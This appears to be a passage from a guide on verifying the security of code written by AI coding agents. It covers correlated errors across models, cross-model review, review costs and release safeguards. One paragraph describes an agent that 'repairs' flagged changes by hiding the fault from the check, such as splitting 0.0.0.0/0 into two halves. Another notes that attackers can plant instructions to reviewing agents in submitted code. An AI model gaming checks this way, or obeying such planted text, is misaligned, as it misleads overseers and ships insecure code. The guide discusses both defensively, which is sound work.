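The second column repeats the calculation with a starting rate of 5%, the rough estimate for ordinary working changes given earlier.

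| | Hard, security-sensitive tasks | Ordinary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 57% | 5% |
| After one pass | 36% | 2.2% |
| After a second, independent pass | 19% | 0.9% |
| After a second pass with the same errors | 36% | 2.2% |

Each independent pass multiplies the odds that a change is insecure by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Two passes bring the probability that an ordinary change is insecure below 1%, but a security-sensitive change would need six. Few teams have six checks that differ enough to count as independent.

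A low starting rate also makes a larger share of the warnings false. With 50 insecure changes in 1,000, the check flags 30 of them and about 48 secure ones, so about 61% of its warnings are wrong. Developers who see so many false warnings every day may start to dismiss warnings without reading them.

These figures cover only changes that pass on the first attempt. Suppose the agent repairs every flagged change until it passes. Suppose also that half of its repairs to insecure changes only hide the fault from the check, as when it replaced `0.0.0.0/0` with two halves of the same range. Then the 228 insecure changes that passed at first and the 171 with hidden faults make 399 insecure changes out of 1,000, or 40%. A team should keep at least one check that the agent can't see or rerun while making repairs.

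### Why independent work contains the same mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, and told them not to discuss it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

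Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, several programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Students at different universities shared such faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

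The specification had already been debugged in an earlier experiment, so Knight and Leveson gave other explanations for why different people go wrong in the same places. One is that some parts of a problem are harder. Another is that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common misconceptions. If so, the faults that survive a first check are the ones a similar second check is most likely to miss.

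The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson stressed that it did not show N-version programming to be useless. But coding agents show the same pattern on the same specification. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) collected 48 working versions from five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the faulty versions used the circle through three points, but the specification concerns the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the first circle is much larger.

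Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting corrects for a fault that only one version has, but when two of the three share a fault, the vote can select their wrong answer.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found similar results for twelve models on 224 contest problems. In about 66% of pairs, the two programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The share was 72% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Attackers look for these unusual inputs. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when the same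 model wrote all five. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

It is unclear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. In Nogueira and colleagues' test, the stronger models' failures differed more from those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared hundreds of models on existing benchmarks, found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. That result comes largely from multiple-choice questions, where there are few ways to be wrong. The Nogueira test is closer to the problem of checking code, but most of the models in it were small or old.

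### Does a second model help?

Reviewing a program is a different task from writing one, so a second model may be a useful reviewer even if it makes the same mistakes as the first when writing. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another developer's model found 56.7%.

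The gain may come from the outside model's ability, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The errors were general, not specifically security flaws. Song also excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

A model can find some of its own mistakes when asked to review its code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), a solver proved that 89 model-written programs were vulnerable, and the models that wrote them recognised 70 as vulnerable. The test included no secure programs, so it doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag secure code.

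A reviewing model that is allowed to edit can also break working code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write solutions to 116 contest problems and another correct them without running anything. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, the share that worked rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired three and broke 13, so the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. A reviewing model should therefore report faults without editing the code, or the team should repeat every check after its edits.

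*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection altogether. It recommends requiring several agents, possibly with different models and prompts, to agree before a change goes ahead. It concedes that writing and reviewing agents from the same model family may share blind spots, and that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the submitted code. Several models may follow the same hidden instruction. A refusal test is not vulnerable to hidden instructions because it only runs the code.

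### When a second check is worth its cost

The value of a second check depends on how many of the faults that the first one missed it would catch. The calculation is:

benefit per change = chance that it is still insecure × share of the remaining faults the check catches × loss from one released fault

Suppose the second check takes an engineer half an hour at $100 an hour, so it costs $50. After the first check, a security-sensitive change still has a 36% chance of being insecure. If the engineer catches 60% of the remaining faults, the second check pays for itself when a released fault would cost more than about $230. For an ordinary change, which has a 2.2% chance of being insecure, that threshold is about $3,800, or about $23,000 if the engineer catches only 10% of the remaining faults. A second check that catches none of them isn't worth paying for, even if it performs well on its own.

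A second check is most likely to catch something new if it uses a different method, a different oracle or a different source for the specification. Take the `None` fault in `can_read`, and suppose the agent's own tests have already passed:

| Second check | What is different | Does it find the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| More tests from the same agent | nothing | unlikely |
| Proof against a contract copied from the code | method | no |
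| Review by another model | possibly the assumptions | perhaps |
| Attack from an account without an organisation | method and oracle | yes, if it tries a document without one |
| Tests from the approved access table, including missing organisations | source of the specification | yes |

The proof uses the most rigorous method in the table but misses the mistake because its contract contains the same one. If the team can run only one more check, it should usually choose one whose expected answers come from a person who knows the rule.

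### Minimum checks for each type of code

The table below starts with code where a missed fault does little harm and is easy to undo. It is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections, not an official standard. If a change fits several rows, the lowest one applies. For example, a limit on guesses at a login code belongs in the last row.

| Type of code | Harm from one missed fault | Can the team undo it? | Minimum checks |
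|---|---|---|---|
| Page layout, tools that use only public data | small | yes | functional tests, a static analyser, and a person's confirmation that the change touches nothing protected |
| Spam filters and general rate limits | grows with the number of attempts | mostly | refusal tests, including forged headers, and an alarm for unusual volume |
| Code that reads files or addresses from strangers | exposed files or a captured server | partly | refusal tests, property tests with a suitable generator, fuzzing with an assertion, a static analyser |
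| Patches for known vulnerabilities | attackers already know where to look | partly | the six-step patch procedure |
| Cloud policies and firewall rules | one rule can open a whole data store | access yes, copied data no | solver comparison with the old version, written upper and lower limits, a person's approval of all new access |
| Access checks on customers' data | permanent leak | no | approved access table, tests on every route, human review from a list of forbidden cases, an attempted exploit |
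| Login, signatures, payments, the central access function | every account at once | no | everything in the row above, plus a proof or comparison with a separately written reference, and a second human reviewer |

For changes to authorization, identity, payments or policy, SRLabs recommends a written list of conditions that must always hold, at least one negative test, and a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output. The last requirement is an easy way to check whether anyone has understood the code.

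The team shouldn't take a majority vote among its checks. If nine checks pass and the tenth produces a working exploit, the code is insecure. A flight computer may need a vote because it has to act at once, but a release can wait while somebody investigates. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how often a vote can discard a correct answer. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority answer was right for only 84.3%, a lower score than the best single model's.

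Investigating every warning takes time. If each of five checks independently flags 5% of secure changes, about 23% of secure changes will get at least one false warning. The extra work is acceptable for changes to the central access function, but probably not for changes to page layout.

### Cutting the cost of human review

Generated code is now much cheaper to write than to review. In September 2026, Haynes calculated that one benchmark run with Claude Fable 5.1 cost $672 in computing and produced 67 secure solutions, or about $10 each. But those 67 were among 156 working solutions, and nobody could tell which were secure without checking them all. Reviewing them at half an hour each and $100 an hour would cost about $7,800.

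The half hour and the hourly rate are assumptions, and Haynes works for Endor Labs, which sells code security tools. The estimate also assumes that reviewers find every fault. If they caught 60%, they would pass about 36 of the 89 insecure solutions. On the other hand, every task in the benchmark was security-sensitive, so far fewer changes in an ordinary batch of 156 would need careful review.

The largest saving therefore comes from sorting the changes. In the earlier example, 20 of the 200 changes a month are security-sensitive. Spending half an hour on each of those 20 costs $1,000, compared with $10,000 for all 200. The sorting should depend on which files, routes and data a change can reach. The agent's description of its own change is a poor guide, because a change labelled "tidy up the export page" may remove a check.

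Automatic checks shorten the review queue if they reject a change with evidence that the agent can use. Such checks include refusal tests, the access table, solver comparisons and exploits run by separate software. If one check caught 60% of the insecure solutions in Haynes' run and wrongly flagged 5% of the secure ones, about 56 solutions would go back to the agent before anybody read them. Reviewing the remaining 100 would cost $5,000. The repaired solutions would join the queue later, so the saving depends on how many come back.

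Tools that report unconfirmed suspicions make the queue longer. SRLabs suggests accepting a finding only if it comes with a small example that reproduces the fault, a failing test, or an explanation of how an attacker's input reaches the dangerous operation. It also recommends merging duplicates and limiting the number of findings per change. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a similar problem with reports from outsiders. In January 2026, they stopped offering rewards for vulnerability reports to reduce poor submissions.

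### Limiting the harm after release

At the rates above, about one in 100 ordinary changes that pass two independent checks would still be insecure. The team should therefore plan the release assuming that a fault has got through.

Failing closed is the protection that takes the least work, provided that refusal is the safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever their outputs differed. A web server can similarly run the old and new access checks on every request for the first week, allow a request only if both checks allow it, and record each disagreement. If the new check is meant to grant additional access, somebody has to confirm those cases before the old check is removed.

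A limited rollout gives the new code to a few customers first. It helps with security only if the team limits whose data the new code can reach, not just who uses it. Suppose 1% of users get a faulty `can_read`. An attacker among them can open any client's documents that have no organisation. If the new code handles only the documents of the company's own test organisation, and the old code handles the rest, the attacker can reach only test documents. A week without complaints is little evidence that the code is secure, since nobody reports a failure they don't notice.

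Logs can reveal such a failure if they record the facts behind each decision as well as the decision itself. For every allowed and refused request, the document server should store the user, the document, both organisations and the action. A separate job can then apply the written rule to the log:

```sql
SELECT * FROM access_log
WHERE decision = 'allow'
  AND (user_org IS NULL
       OR document_org IS NULL
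       OR user_org <> document_org);
```

The two `IS NULL` lines are necessary because SQL doesn't count a comparison with a missing value as true. Without them, the query would miss the fault it is meant to find. Any row it returns is a request the server should have refused.

A long run of refused requests for consecutive document numbers suggests that somebody is probing the server. If a release cuts refusals from 300 a day to none, the most likely explanation is that a check has stopped working.

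Rolling back restores the old code but can't take back documents that have already been copied. The team may also have to cancel login sessions, replace secret keys and tell customers what was exposed. The old version may contain a vulnerability that the new one fixed, so the team needs a list of versions it must not restore. A switch that turns off a single feature, such as the export route, is often safer than a full rollback.

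A passed check applies only to the exact version checked. The team should therefore rerun the tests after every change to the code, its libraries or its configuration. New data can also make safe code unsafe, as happened with `can_read` after records without an organisation were imported.

### What official bodies advise

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the subject mainly through its general advice on secure software. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds practices for developing AI models rather than for checking the code they write. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft update to the general framework that was open for comment until 30 January 2026. In April 2026, it was still the latest entry on NIST's list of updates.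 According to *SSDF 1.2 Changes Ahead*, an article by the security vendor Cycode, the draft covers release testing, controlled rollout and rollback that doesn't reintroduce known vulnerabilities.

In a post of 24 March 2026, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that vibe coding currently poses an "intolerable risk" for many organisations, Computer Weekly reports. He also saw "glimpses of a new paradigm" in it. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said the same day that the tools must be designed and trained not to introduce vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*.

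SC Magazine UK's *AI coding tools must not propagate vulnerabilities, says NCSC head* reports that the NCSC wants models to write secure code by default and have a provable origin, AI to audit all code, and fixed technical limits to restrict what the code can do. The fixed limits have the advantage of not depending on any model being right. For example, if the document server's search feature uses a read-only database account, a fault in the feature can't delete anything from the database.

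The *Security* guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, tells staff to examine generated code as closely as a third-party contribution and requires the code to pass the same security gates as handwritten code.
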